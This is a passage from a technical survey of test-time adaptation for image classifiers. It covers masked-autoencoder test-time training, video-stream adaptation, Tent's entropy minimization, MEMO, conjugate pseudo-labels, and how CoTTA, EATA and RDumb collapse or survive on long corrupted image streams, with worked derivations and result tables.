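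For each test image, their program hid a different random 75% of the patches in each of 128 copies and took 20 gradient steps on the reconstruction loss. It then classified the complete image and restored the weights before the next one. This raised average accuracy on the most severe ImageNet-C images from 32.1% to 43.3%. Rotation training had gained only two points when its weights were also reset after each image. The networks differed greatly in size and design, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the task alone. But reconstruction also did better on the chiton images, where it gained 21 correct answers and rotation had lost eight.

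The original training had to suit the test-time updates. Gandelsman and colleagues took an encoder that other researchers had trained on reconstruction, froze it and trained only a classifier on top. Fine-tuning the encoder to recognize objects, the more usual approach, gave a better static network, with an average of 34.4%, but worked poorly with test-time training. The fine-tuned encoder's features had developed purely for recognition, and updates on the reconstruction loss destroyed features that the classifier relied on.

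Resetting the network after each image doesn't prevent damage while it trains on that image. With AdamW, the optimizer used in the original training, accuracy fell after too many steps, but with plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum it was still improving after 20. An optimizer that tolerates extra steps is useful because a developer facing an unknown shift has no labelled images for deciding when to stop. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) handled this differently for networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. These networks also overfitted to their single test input, so the method set aside part of the measurement and used the error on that part to decide when to stop.

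Gandelsman and colleagues also offered a theory of why reconstruction helps, using a linear model. The model summarizes its training data in a covariance matrix S, and adapts to a test image x by mixing in that image:

M = (1 − α) S + α x xᵀ

With α = 0 the model is static and biased towards the old distribution. Setting α = 1 makes it forget the training data and rely on a single image, so anything peculiar to that image can distort its predictions. They proved in this simple setting that, for corruptions that rotate or reflect the input vectors, some value of α above zero gives a lower average error than the static model. Nothing suggests that forgetting the training data entirely would also help.

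### How much of a video to remember

Consecutive frames in ordinary video resemble each other, but the scene eventually changes, so old frames become less useful. The 2020 experiments could not show this because every image in a stream had the same corruption, which made earlier images as relevant as recent ones. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, using the masked-autoencoder task.

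To use information from earlier frames, the online method carries the updated weights from each frame to the next and draws its training images from the latest 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video. It takes one gradient step per frame and restores the original trained weights at the start of each new video.

They tested it on *segmentation*, in which a network marks the regions of an image that belong to each object or class. The driving videos came from KITTI-STEP, an existing collection. COCO Videos is their own set of three videos, each about five minutes long, filmed by a person walking around. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

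| Training during use | COCO Videos, individual objects | KITTI-STEP test videos, classes |
|---|---|---|
| None (static, trained on both tasks) | 16.5 | 52.5 |
| Current frame only, then a reset | 35.4 | 52.5 |
| All frames of the video, shuffled | 33.6 | 51.2 |
| Online, with a 16-frame window | 37.6 | 54.3 |

Training on the whole video in advance did worse than the online method, even though it used future frames and Wang and colleagues chose its best stopping point using the true labels. On the driving videos, it did worse than not training on the video. A network that must suit every scene in a video seems to adapt less well to the current one. But on COCO Videos, most of the improvement came from training on the current frame, and memory added only about two points.

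When Wang and colleagues shuffled the frames of the KITTI-STEP validation videos, the online method did worse than an ordinary static network. Online training had still produced large gains on shuffled images in 2020, because what a network learned about the noise in one photograph applied to any other noisy photograph. What it learns about one street helps little with a frame from another. Mikolov and colleagues may have had the same problem in 2010 with disconnected newspaper sentences.

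A theorem describes the choice of window. Let k be the number of frames in the window, d the most that one frame can differ from the next, and σ² the variance of the difference between the auxiliary gradient and the main one. Under assumptions that include a strongly convex main loss near its minimum, the excess loss is at most proportional to

k²β²d² + σ²/k

The first term grows with the window because old frames show a different scene. The second shrinks because averaging over more frames reduces noise in the gradient. Suppose β²d² = 1 and σ² = 2,000. A single frame gives 1 + 2,000 = 2,001, ten frames give 100 + 200 = 300, and 100 frames give 10,000 + 20 = 10,020. Ten is the best choice here. In general, the minimum is at k = (σ²/2β²d²)^(1/3), so the faster the scene changes, the shorter the window should be. (Wang and colleagues give the formula without the 2, which doesn't affect this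 conclusion.)

The theorem assumes that the auxiliary gradient equals the main gradient plus noise that averages to zero. This is a much stronger assumption than a positive inner product between the two gradients. It excludes the failure in TTT++, where the auxiliary task steadily moves the features in a wrong direction, so averaging over a longer window would not remove the error.

These results strengthen the case for Sun and colleagues' suggestion about forgetting, since dropping old frames improved predictions. But they concern forgetting earlier parts of a video, not the original training. The longest videos allowed only a few thousand updates before a reset, and no experiment tested the network on ordinary photographs afterwards. Wang and colleagues also compared the changing weights to the hidden state of a recurrent network, an idea that *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) built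 into the layers of a network.

### The cost of updating

Sun and colleagues estimated that their method multiplies the computation for one image by

2 × batch size × number of steps

The factor of 2 accounts for the forward and backward passes. With batches of 32 copies, for example, ten steps would take 640 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction, and the online version's single step would take 64 times as much.

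Sun and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce computation, both tested only briefly. One step with a learning rate ten times higher worked almost as well as ten normal steps. The program could also skip test-time training on images with a low rotation loss. About 80% of images fell below the threshold, and skipping them had little effect on accuracy because the other 20% included most of the images the network misclassified.

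The auxiliary task has to be part of the original training, so Niu and colleagues consider the method most suitable when developers can design a task relevant to the main one and include it in that training.

Updates took less computation on video because the weights from the previous frame were already a good starting point. Wang and colleagues needed one step per frame, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues had used 20 per image. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the static network took 1.8 seconds per frame and the updating network took 4.1. The test videos ran at ten frames per second, so neither network could have kept up with a live camera on that hardware.

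## Tent: adapting by making predictions more confident (2021)

Most classifiers were never trained on an auxiliary task, so they cannot use test-time training. Tent, which Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021, needs only the class predictions that a network already makes. Tent's approach, entropy minimization, has since become the dominant choice for many test-time adaptation methods, according to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026).

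### Entropy as an addition to labelled training

The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples have labels. In 2005, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, trained classifiers to minimize

(loss on labelled examples) + λ × (entropy of predictions on unlabelled examples)

The second term pushes the boundary between classes into regions with few unlabelled examples. This makes sense if each class forms its own cluster, because the true boundary then probably lies in the gap between clusters.

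They tested this on points drawn from two overlapping clusters, one for each class. The entropy term lowered the average error rate across 75 setups from 14.9% to 14.1%. Knowing every label would have lowered it to 10.4%. The unlabelled points helped most when the classes overlapped little.

Grandvalet and Bengio then drew the true class boundary through the middle of each cluster, so the gap between clusters was misleading. The entropy term did no harm, because they chose λ by testing different values on labelled examples, and the chosen values were near zero.

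A related method trains on *pseudo-labels*. Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013) trained a network on its own most probable class as if that were the true label. Lee noted that this is in effect the same as adding an entropy term.

Tent keeps the entropy term and drops the labelled examples. As a result, nothing trains the classifier toward correct answers, and there are no labels to check whether the entropy term is doing harm.

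Wang and colleagues found that confident predictions were more often correct, and that heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the true loss. Entropy can therefore indicate roughly how severe a shift is without any labels. Lowering the entropy does not necessarily undo the damage, however. When they ran Tent on all 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, entropy and loss both fell in most cases, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22.

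### The algorithm

Tent updates only the scale γ and the shift β of each normalization layer, which make up less than 1% of the network's weights. For each batch of test images, the program does the following:

1. It passes the images through the network. Each normalization layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch in place of the stored training statistics.
2. It outputs the resulting predictions.
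3. It computes the average entropy of these predictions.
4. It takes one gradient step on γ and β in every normalization layer.

The new γ and β first affect predictions on the next batch. On ImageNet-C, one pass through 50,000 images takes 782 steps with batches of 64. An offline version updates the network over a full pass and then makes new predictions for every image.

Changing γ and β can adjust how much each feature influences later layers. A smaller γ weakens a feature that noise has made unreliable, and a larger γ can amplify one that still separates the classes.

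Wang and colleagues avoided updating the other weights because they are the model's only record of its training data. When they updated every weight, the network never improved on its static version. Updating only the last layer helped at first, but further steps made the network worse. The best weights to update depend on the shift, however. A network trained on computer-rendered objects misclassified 56.1% of real photographs in 12 classes. Tent lowered this to 45.6%, and updating everything except the final classifier lowered it to 39.6%.

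Putting all the probability on the top class reduces a single prediction's entropy to zero. Tent makes this harder by using the same γ and β for the whole batch, so one change has to make the predictions for many different images more confident. This protection is only partial, because a network that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence also produces zero-entropy predictions.

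### What a step does to one prediction

With two classes, a network can output a single number z, called a *logit*, which gives the first class the probability p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

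Because p(1 − p) is always positive, the gradient has the opposite sign to z. A descent step therefore raises a positive logit and lowers a negative one, which makes the model more confident in its current prediction.

The table compares this gradient with that of the ordinary loss on a labelled example, when the network favours the first class. A negative gradient means the step raises z.

| Probability p | Entropy gradient | Labelled gradient, answer right | Labelled gradient, answer wrong |
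|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.097 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 0.9 | −0.198 | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| 0.99 | −0.045 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

When the network is wrong, entropy minimization reinforces its answer. Training on a label would correct the answer, most strongly when the network was confident. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) points out that entropy is the same for z and −z, so it cannot distinguish between two classifiers that are equally confident but give opposite answers.

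The entropy gradient is strongest at a probability of about 0.82 and fades as the prediction approaches certainty. This limits the damage from very confident mistakes, but very confident correct predictions also contribute little. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) proposed replacing entropy with a likelihood ratio. With two classes, the loss becomes −log(p/(1 − p)) = −z for the favoured class, and its gradient is the same size at every level of confidence. The loss has no lower limit, so the network's design has to stop the logits from growing indefinitely.

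### How strengthening current answers can correct mistakes

Tent trains the network to be more confident in its current predictions, so it can correct a mistake only through the weights that images share. Suppose a network recognizes most dogs in fog but narrowly mistakes one for a cat. A change to γ that makes it more confident about the other dogs may also raise the probability of "dog" for this one. This works only if correct predictions contribute more to the total gradient than wrong ones, and if the changes that strengthen them also help with the misclassified images.

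*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that has learned to rely partly on a misleading feature. For example, a digit's colour might match its class in the training data but be random in use. Suppose the digit's shape adds 3 to the logit of the correct class, and the colour randomly adds or subtracts 1. The logit is then 4 or 2, so the answer is always right, and the average entropy is 0.23. Ignoring colour would make every logit 3 and lower the entropy to 0.19, so entropy minimization favours ignoring it.

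If the shape adds only 0.5, the logit is 1.5 or −0.5, so half the answers are wrong and the average entropy is 0.57. Ignoring colour would make every answer right but raise the entropy to 0.66, so minimizing entropy favours keeping the misleading feature.

Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, entropy minimization makes a linear classifier stop using the misleading feature. The classes must be well separated, and the classifier must start out reasonably accurate without relying too heavily on that feature. Its confidence must also vary continuously across the examples, from high to low. If it is already certain about most examples, their gradients are close to zero, and a small group of uncertain ones can increase its reliance on the misleading feature.

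Their experiments with coloured MNIST digits showed how much starting accuracy can matter. When colour had matched the class for 95% of the training digits, entropy minimization raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 82% to 91%. When it had matched for 97%, the network relied more on colour, and entropy minimization lowered its accuracy from 72% to 67%. So even a network that is usually right can get worse if its mistakes share a cause.

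Even when the method helps overall, it also makes some correct answers wrong. In a version with two classes, entropy minimization corrected 349 of the 10,000 test digits and introduced mistakes on 86 others, raising accuracy from 94% to 96%. These networks adapted to a fixed set of unlabelled digits before the test, so the experiments support the explanation but don't measure Tent's performance on a stream.

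*The Entropy Enigma* (2024) gives a similar account, in which the early steps of entropy minimization gather the test images into clusters and the trained network provides good starting positions for the cluster centres.

### Two sources of improvement

Tent replaces the normalization statistics and also takes gradient steps. Schneider and colleagues (2020) had already studied replacing the statistics without gradient steps, as had Nado, Padhy and colleagues in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020).

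Nado and colleagues pointed out that many systems already process inputs in batches for efficiency, so computing new statistics takes little extra computation. They also found that the network tended to be uncertain about features normalized with the new statistics. This probably helps Tent, since a network that makes confident mistakes is a bad starting point for entropy minimization. When Wang and colleagues updated γ and β but kept the stored statistics, errors increased, and Tent sometimes did no better than new statistics alone.

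The table gives error rates. Except for the static ImageNet-C figure, which comes from Schneider and colleagues, the numbers are from the Tent experiments.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 40.8% | 67.2% | 60.8% |
| New normalization statistics | 17.3% | 42.6% | 49.9% |
| New statistics and gradient steps (Tent) | 14.3% | 37.3% | 44.0% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the new statistics account for 23.5 points (89%) of Tent's 26.5-point reduction in error. They account for 82% of the reduction on CIFAR-100-C and about 65% on ImageNet-C. The CIFAR figures use the offline version and the most severe corruptions, while the ImageNet-C figures for Tent and for new statistics use online updating and average over all five severities.

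Wang and colleagues also compared the networks' internal features. New normalization statistics made the features of noisy images more like those of clean ones. Tent moved the noisy images' features away from the clean ones but closer to those of a network that had adapted using the true labels. Tent's gradient steps therefore seem to do something different from normalization.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) includes a replication that separated the two sources at each severity. It used a larger network on CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 200 images and online updating. The table gives accuracy.

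| Severity | Static | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (most severe) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

The gradient steps added 0.5 points at the lowest severity and 1.9 at the highest, where the static network did worse. The steps need a good starting point, and they had one even at the highest severity, because they start from the predictions made with the new statistics, about 80% of which were correct. With the most severe impulse noise, the static network classified 27.1% of the images correctly. New statistics raised this to 63.7%, and Tent reached 67.0%.

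Tent did worse than the static network in 6 of the 75 conditions, mostly under mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the static network already handled well. The largest loss was 1.1 points, under the mildest brightness change. Updating the normalization statistics alone lost 0.8 points there, so that step caused most of the loss.

### House numbers and handwritten digits

Tent's failure on the shift from handwritten digits (MNIST) to house numbers (SVHN) contrasts with its success in the opposite direction.

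| Shift | Static error | Error with Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SVHN, tested on MNIST | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| Trained on MNIST, tested on SVHN | 71.3% | 79.8% |

In the successful direction, the network classified more than four in five digits correctly before adaptation. New statistics alone lowered the error to 15.7%, and one pass of Tent lowered it to 10.0%. The error fell further with more passes through the test images, to 8.2% after ten and 6.5% after 100.

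A network trained on plain handwritten digits is much less prepared for house numbers, which have colours, backgrounds and neighbouring digits. The result reflects both parts of Tent, so some of the harm may have come from the new statistics as well as from strengthening wrong answers.

The network's predictions were still right more often than the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common digits, but not often enough for the adaptation to count as a success. Wang and colleagues could recognize the failure only because they had labels for the test images. They could not have detected it from the entropy alone, because Tent lowers entropy whether the predictions are right or wrong.

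Tent also did not improve results on two test sets with subtler shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which is a similar re-creation of the ImageNet test set. These sets have no obvious shared corruption that new normalization statistics or a few scale and shift parameters could correct. Rotation training had slightly lowered the error on CIFAR-10.1, so adaptation can help there.

### MEMO: adapting to one image

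Tent needs many predictions for each step, and a network that labels every pixel makes enough of them from a single photograph. Wang and colleagues took a network trained on street scenes from a video game, adapted it to real streets, and measured how well its labelled regions overlapped the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Without adaptation, the network scored 28.8. With Tent, it scored 35.8 when it adapted to the whole test set, and 36.4 when it took ten steps on each image and reset before the next.

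An ordinary classifier makes only one prediction per image. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, got around this by making altered copies of the image. For each test image, their program does the following:

1. It makes a set of copies with random changes to colour, shape and position.
2. It averages the class probabilities that the network assigns to the copies.
3. It takes one gradient step on the entropy of this average, which changes all the weights.
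4. It classifies the original image with the new weights.
5. It restores the trained weights before the next image.

Taking the entropy of the average penalizes disagreement between the copies. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on one copy and "dog" a probability of 0.99 on another. Tent's loss would be 0.06, the entropy of each prediction. The averaged prediction gives each class a probability of 0.5, so its entropy is 0.69. The network can lower this loss only by moving towards the same answer on both copies. But the loss is also low if the network confidently calls every copy a cat when the animal is a dog.

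Zhang and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 and RVT, an image transformer designed to resist distribution shift. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that are especially hard to classify. The ImageNet-C columns show mean corruption error, and the other columns show error rates.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | RVT, ImageNet-C | RVT, ImageNet-R | RVT, ImageNet-A |
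|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 76.7 | 63.9% | 49.4 | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| Average over copies, no update | 77.9 | 61.3% | 53.0 | 49.0% | 68.9% |
| Statistics adjusted to one image | 71.4 | 61.1% | 48.0 | 51.1% | 74.4% |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8% | 40.6 | 43.8% | 69.8% |
| Tent, online | 54.4 | 57.7% | 46.8 | 50.7% | 82.1% |

MEMO includes the single-image adjustment, which averages the image's statistics with the stored training statistics, using weights of 1/17 and 16/17. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, this adjustment accounts for 5.3 of MEMO's 6.8 points of improvement. Tent did far better on this benchmark because it could learn about each corruption from thousands of images.

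The ImageNet-A images share no corruption, and the static RVT model misclassified most of them. Online Tent raised the model's error by 8.2 points, while MEMO lowered it by 4.1. Averaging predictions over the augmented copies of each image, without updating the model, lowered the error by 5.0 points.

MEMO keeps most of its benefit without its penalty for disagreement. Zhang and colleagues replaced the entropy of the average prediction with the average entropy of the copies' predictions, which rewards only confidence. RVT's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C rose only from 40.6 to 41.2, and its error on ImageNet-R from 43.8% to 44.2%. On ImageNet-A, the simpler loss did slightly better.

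The copies also take time. With 64 copies, ResNet-50 took about 0.97 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds when it only adjusted its statistics. Four copies reduced the time to 0.10 seconds and still gave a substantial improvement.

MEMO depends on restoring the weights. When Zhang and colleagues let the changes accumulate from one image to the next in preliminary tests, the network tended to assign every image to the same class with complete confidence.

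### Why entropy suits most classifiers

Many losses would make a classifier more confident, and Wang and colleagues chose entropy largely on empirical grounds. Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, searched for the best loss automatically. Their loss function was a small neural network that took a classifier's outputs for an image and returned a number. They updated the classifier with a gradient step to lower that number, then used true labels to adjust the small network so that these steps would improve the classifier as much as possible.

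They trained the loss on four types of image corruption and tested it on the 15 types in CIFAR-10-C. The learned loss gave an error of 12.35%, compared with 13.14% for Tent. When plotted, it closely resembled the entropy computed after dividing the classifier's outputs by a constant T, called the *temperature*. Using this adjusted entropy directly as the loss gave an error of 12.32%.

For a classifier trained with squared loss instead of the usual *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, the search found a different loss, approximately a negative square of the outputs. Adapting with this loss gave an error of 13.48%, compared with 14.57% for entropy.

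Goyal and colleagues explained both results with one formula. Many training losses have the form

L(h, y) = f(h) − yᵀh

where h is the vector of outputs and y represents the true label. For cross-entropy, f(h) = log Σ exp(h_i). If f is convex, the loss on an example is lowest when ∇f(h) = y. A well-trained classifier should roughly satisfy this equation, so when y is missing, ∇f(h) can stand in for it. They call this substitute a *conjugate pseudo-label*. Putting it into the loss gives

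L(h) = f(h) − ∇f(h)ᵀh

For cross-entropy, ∇f(h) is the vector of predicted probabilities p, and the formula becomes

log Σ exp(h_i) − Σ p_i h_i = −Σ p_i log p_i

which is the entropy. For squared loss, f(h) = ½‖h‖² and ∇f(h) = h, so the formula gives −½‖h‖², in line with the search.

The pseudo-label has to change along with the output. In the two-class case, the gradient of cross-entropy with a fixed pseudo-label ỹ is p − ỹ, which is zero when ỹ equals p. Letting the pseudo-label change with z adds the term −z p(1 − p), which is the entropy gradient derived above.

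The explanation assumes that the trained classifier is still close to the best one for the shifted data. That is plausible for moderate corruption, but not for a network trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN. The theory explains the form of the loss but not when it will help, and Goyal and colleagues left open which real shifts suit this kind of self-training.

Tuning the temperature reduced error on CIFAR-100-C. Ordinary entropy minimization had an error of 41.2%, and a version of MEMO that adapts to batches had 38.5%. With a well-chosen temperature, the error fell to 36.1% for entropy minimization and 37.4% for MEMO. Goyal and colleagues suggested that the temperature makes the model's predictions less confident, which keeps updates from changing the model too much.

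The two-class gradient suggests another possible reason. With T = 2, the gradient's size rises from 0.045 to 0.095 at a probability of 0.99 and falls from 0.097 to 0.025 at 0.6. Confident predictions, which are more often right, then have more influence on the update. But Goyal and colleagues chose the temperature using labelled images with other corruptions, and a developer may not have such images.

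The formula also gives adaptation losses for newer training methods. PolyLoss is cross-entropy plus a term proportional to one minus the true class's probability. A classifier trained with PolyLoss on SVHN had an error of 28.3% on MNIST before adaptation. Entropy minimization lowered the error to 14.3%, and using the matching conjugate loss instead lowered it to 10.7%.

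## Collapse on streams of millions of images (2022 to 2026)

The original experiments tested Tent on one corruption at a time and restored the trained weights before the next. A camera in use isn't told when fog turns to rain, so it has no obvious moment to reset. In 2022, two groups ran Tent through a series of corruptions without resets. It ended up performing far worse than a static network, and each group proposed a method meant to keep working for longer.

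### CoTTA and EATA

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, tested a network on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in sequence, at the highest severity. Tent's error on the first corruption was 37.2%, compared with 73.0% for the static network. By the last corruption, Tent's error had risen to 90.4%, while the static network's was 41.2%.

Their method, CoTTA, keeps two adapting copies of the network, a student and a teacher. For each batch, the program does the following:

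1. The teacher predicts the classes. If the original trained network is unsure about an image, the teacher also averages its predictions over randomly altered copies (32 in the CIFAR tests).
2. A gradient step moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
4. Each of the student's weights has a 1% chance of returning to its trained value.

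The teacher changes slowly, so a few bad batches barely affect the predictions the student learns from. Random restoration limits how far the student can drift by moving each weight, on average, 1% of the way back to its trained value at every step, as the decay term in Krause's update rule would with λ = 0.01.

On CIFAR-10-C, new normalization statistics alone gave an average error of 20.4%, and Tent without resets gave 20.7%. The averaged teacher lowered the error to 18.3%, the altered copies to 17.4%, and random restoration to 16.2%.

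Niu, Wu and colleagues proposed EATA in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022). EATA keeps Tent's loss but trains on fewer images. It skips an image if the entropy of the prediction exceeds 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. This threshold is 2.76 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. EATA also skips an image if the prediction is too similar to the running average of earlier ones. It gives more weight to the remaining images with more confident predictions. For example, an image with an entropy of 1 has 5.8 times the weight of one at the threshold.

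With the most severe Gaussian noise, skipping uncertain images reduced the error from 71.6% with Tent to 65.7%. Also skipping redundant images reduced it to 65.0%, and the network trained on only 19,121 of the 50,000 images.

EATA also adds a penalty to the loss:

β Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i⁰ is the trained value of weight i, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The importance ω_i is the weight's average squared gradient on a small set of ordinary images, which the developer has to supply. The more a weight matters for ordinary images, the more the penalty limits changes to it. Krause and colleagues had scaled their decay term by the size of past gradients for a similar reason.

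Niu and colleagues then ran both methods through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C without resets. After three corruptions, Tent's accuracy was falling towards zero, even on clean images. EATA remained accurate on all 15, and its accuracy on clean images stayed close to the original.

The tests in which both new methods seemed to solve the problem were short. To measure long-term performance, Wang and colleagues ran CoTTA on 400 street photographs each of fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated the sequence ten times. A camera taking ten frames per second would record those 16,000 images in less than half an hour.

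### A longer stream of constant difficulty

By 2023, the usual long test joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C into one stream of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argued in *RDumb* that this was still too short to show whether a method would eventually collapse. The corruptions also differ greatly in difficulty, so a fall in accuracy may mean only that the images have become harder. And the stream switches abruptly from one corruption to the next, whereas changes such as nightfall or dust building up on a lens are gradual.

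Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to each image. Each corruption has 21 severity levels, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. To get from motion blur to Gaussian noise, for example, the program starts with blur alone. At each step it either reduces the blur or increases the noise by one level, until only noise remains. It then moves from noise to another corruption in the same way.

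To keep the difficulty constant, Press and colleagues first measured how hard each mixture is, using a static ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images per mixture. With 15 × 14 ordered pairs of corruptions and 21 × 21 pairs of severities, this took about 463 million images. The program then chooses a sequence of mixtures that keeps the static network's accuracy close to a target of 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard).

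Each mixture lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images. At medium difficulty, a transition takes about 34 mixtures on average, so at 2,000 images per mixture, one corruption replaces another over roughly 68,000 images. Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 steps with batches of 64. The three durations and three random orders of corruptions give nine runs at each difficulty.

### Accuracy over 7.5 million images

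The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy over whole runs. All the adapting methods use the normalization statistics of the current batch.

| Method | 750,000-image stream | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalization statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
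| EATA without its weight penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the shorter stream, CoTTA and EATA without its penalty were far more accurate than the static network, but both collapsed over 7.5 million images of medium difficulty. CoTTA might have lasted longer if it had restored more of its weights at each step. Press and colleagues report restoring 0.1% per step, a tenth of the rate in the 2022 paper.

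Goyal and colleagues' conjugate pseudo-labels had improved on Tent over short streams, but they averaged 0.2% accuracy at medium difficulty, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

Re-estimating the normalization statistics never led to collapse, because the program computes them from the current batch only. The gradient steps must therefore have caused the failures. At medium difficulty, though, EATA's gradient steps added 7.5 points to the result of re-estimating the statistics alone.

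RDumb is EATA without the weight penalty, but with a full reset every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Because the schedule is fixed, it needs no markers like the book boundaries in the dynamic evaluation experiments. Press and colleagues chose the interval using four types of corruption that the benchmark leaves out. Accuracy on these was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 steps, and 46.4% with one every 2,000 steps.

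Such frequent resets work because adaptation is fast. On these held-out corruptions, EATA without its penalty reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and its accuracy then fell more slowly than it had risen. A network that resets every 1,000 steps therefore spends most of its time near its best accuracy.

Among the earlier methods that take gradient steps, only EATA beat the static ResNet-50 at all three difficulties, but it failed with a vision transformer. On the medium runs, the transformer's accuracy was 42.0% when static, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb. The failure did not appear on the shorter stream, where the transformer scored 40.1% when static and 44.4% with EATA.

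Doubling β, the strength of EATA's penalty, lowered the transformer's accuracy from 38.5% to 16.5%. This may be because a gradient step on a very strong penalty can push a weight past its trained value, though Press and colleagues did not test this explanation. Krause and colleagues had capped their decay term to prevent such overshooting.

Regular resets don't guarantee an improvement either. On the hard runs, a Swin transformer's accuracy was 9.3% without adaptation, 8.6% with EATA and 8.0% with RDumb. Resets stop damage from building up indefinitely, but the network can still get worse within each 1,000-step interval.

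### How a shared bias leads to a single class

Tent's loss can cause collapse because inputs share weights. As shown earlier for two classes, a step on the entropy gradient raises positive logits and lowers negative ones. Suppose three inputs have logits of 2.2, 0.4 and −0.4, so the network assigns two inputs to the first class and one to the second. Suppose also that the update can change only a bias b, which adds the same amount to all three logits. The slope of the total entropy with respect to b is

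−Σ z p(1 − p) = −(0.198 + 0.096 − 0.096) = −0.198

The two uncertain inputs cancel, so the confident one determines the direction. The slope is negative, so gradient descent raises b.

| Bias b | Logits | Average entropy | Inputs assigned to the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2, 0.4, −0.4 | 0.56 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.7, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.51 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 4.2, 2.4, 1.6 | 0.27 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 6.2, 4.4, 3.6 | 0.07 | 3 of 3 |

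With a learning rate of 0.1 on the average entropy, the third input changes class after about 46 steps. It then pushes the bias up as well, so no input opposes the drift. When the bias reaches 4, a new input whose logit would originally have been −2.2 gets 1.8 and also pushes the bias higher.

Balanced classes do not always prevent this. The gradients from two inputs with logits of 0.4 and −0.4 cancel, but if the bias happens to rise by 0.1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.3. The positive input now has the stronger gradient, so the bias keeps rising. Confident predictions correct such a shift, because the entropy gradient weakens once a logit's magnitude exceeds about 1.5. If logits of 2.2 and −2.2 become 2.3 and −2.1, the negative input has the stronger gradient and brings the bias back down.

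In this example, uncertain predictions make the bias unstable and confident ones stabilize it, which is another reason for EATA to skip uncertain images. A real network has thousands of shared weights, including the shift β in every normalization layer, and its predictions can collapse into any of many classes.

### Passing through a good solution

Press and colleagues built a two-dimensional model in which collapse does not depend on unbalanced classes or small batches. One class of points lies to the left and the other to the right. A normalization layer rescales the two coordinates, and a linear classifier separates the classes. To create a distribution shift, they rotated the points slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. Tent then adjusted only the two scales, using all 300,000 points at every step.

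With moderate noise, the scales settled where accuracy was high. Accuracy also rose at first with stronger noise, but the scales kept changing until the classifier relied on the noise. A large noise value multiplied by a large scale gives a confident prediction, so entropy continued to fall while accuracy collapsed.

Here, minimizing the loss leads to an inaccurate solution, and adaptation only passes through the accurate one on the way. A lower learning rate would delay the collapse without preventing it. Early results can mislead because, in this model, successful and unsuccessful runs both begin with an improvement.

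The model predicts that the scales will keep growing, and Press and colleagues found the same growth in a ResNet-50 running EATA without its penalty or resets. But the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size is a poor warning sign. They concluded that penalizing weight size isn't enough to prevent collapse.

### Clusters that move away from their classes

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and three co-authors ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps on each of many sets of corrupted images, and compared the network's features with those of the original training classes.

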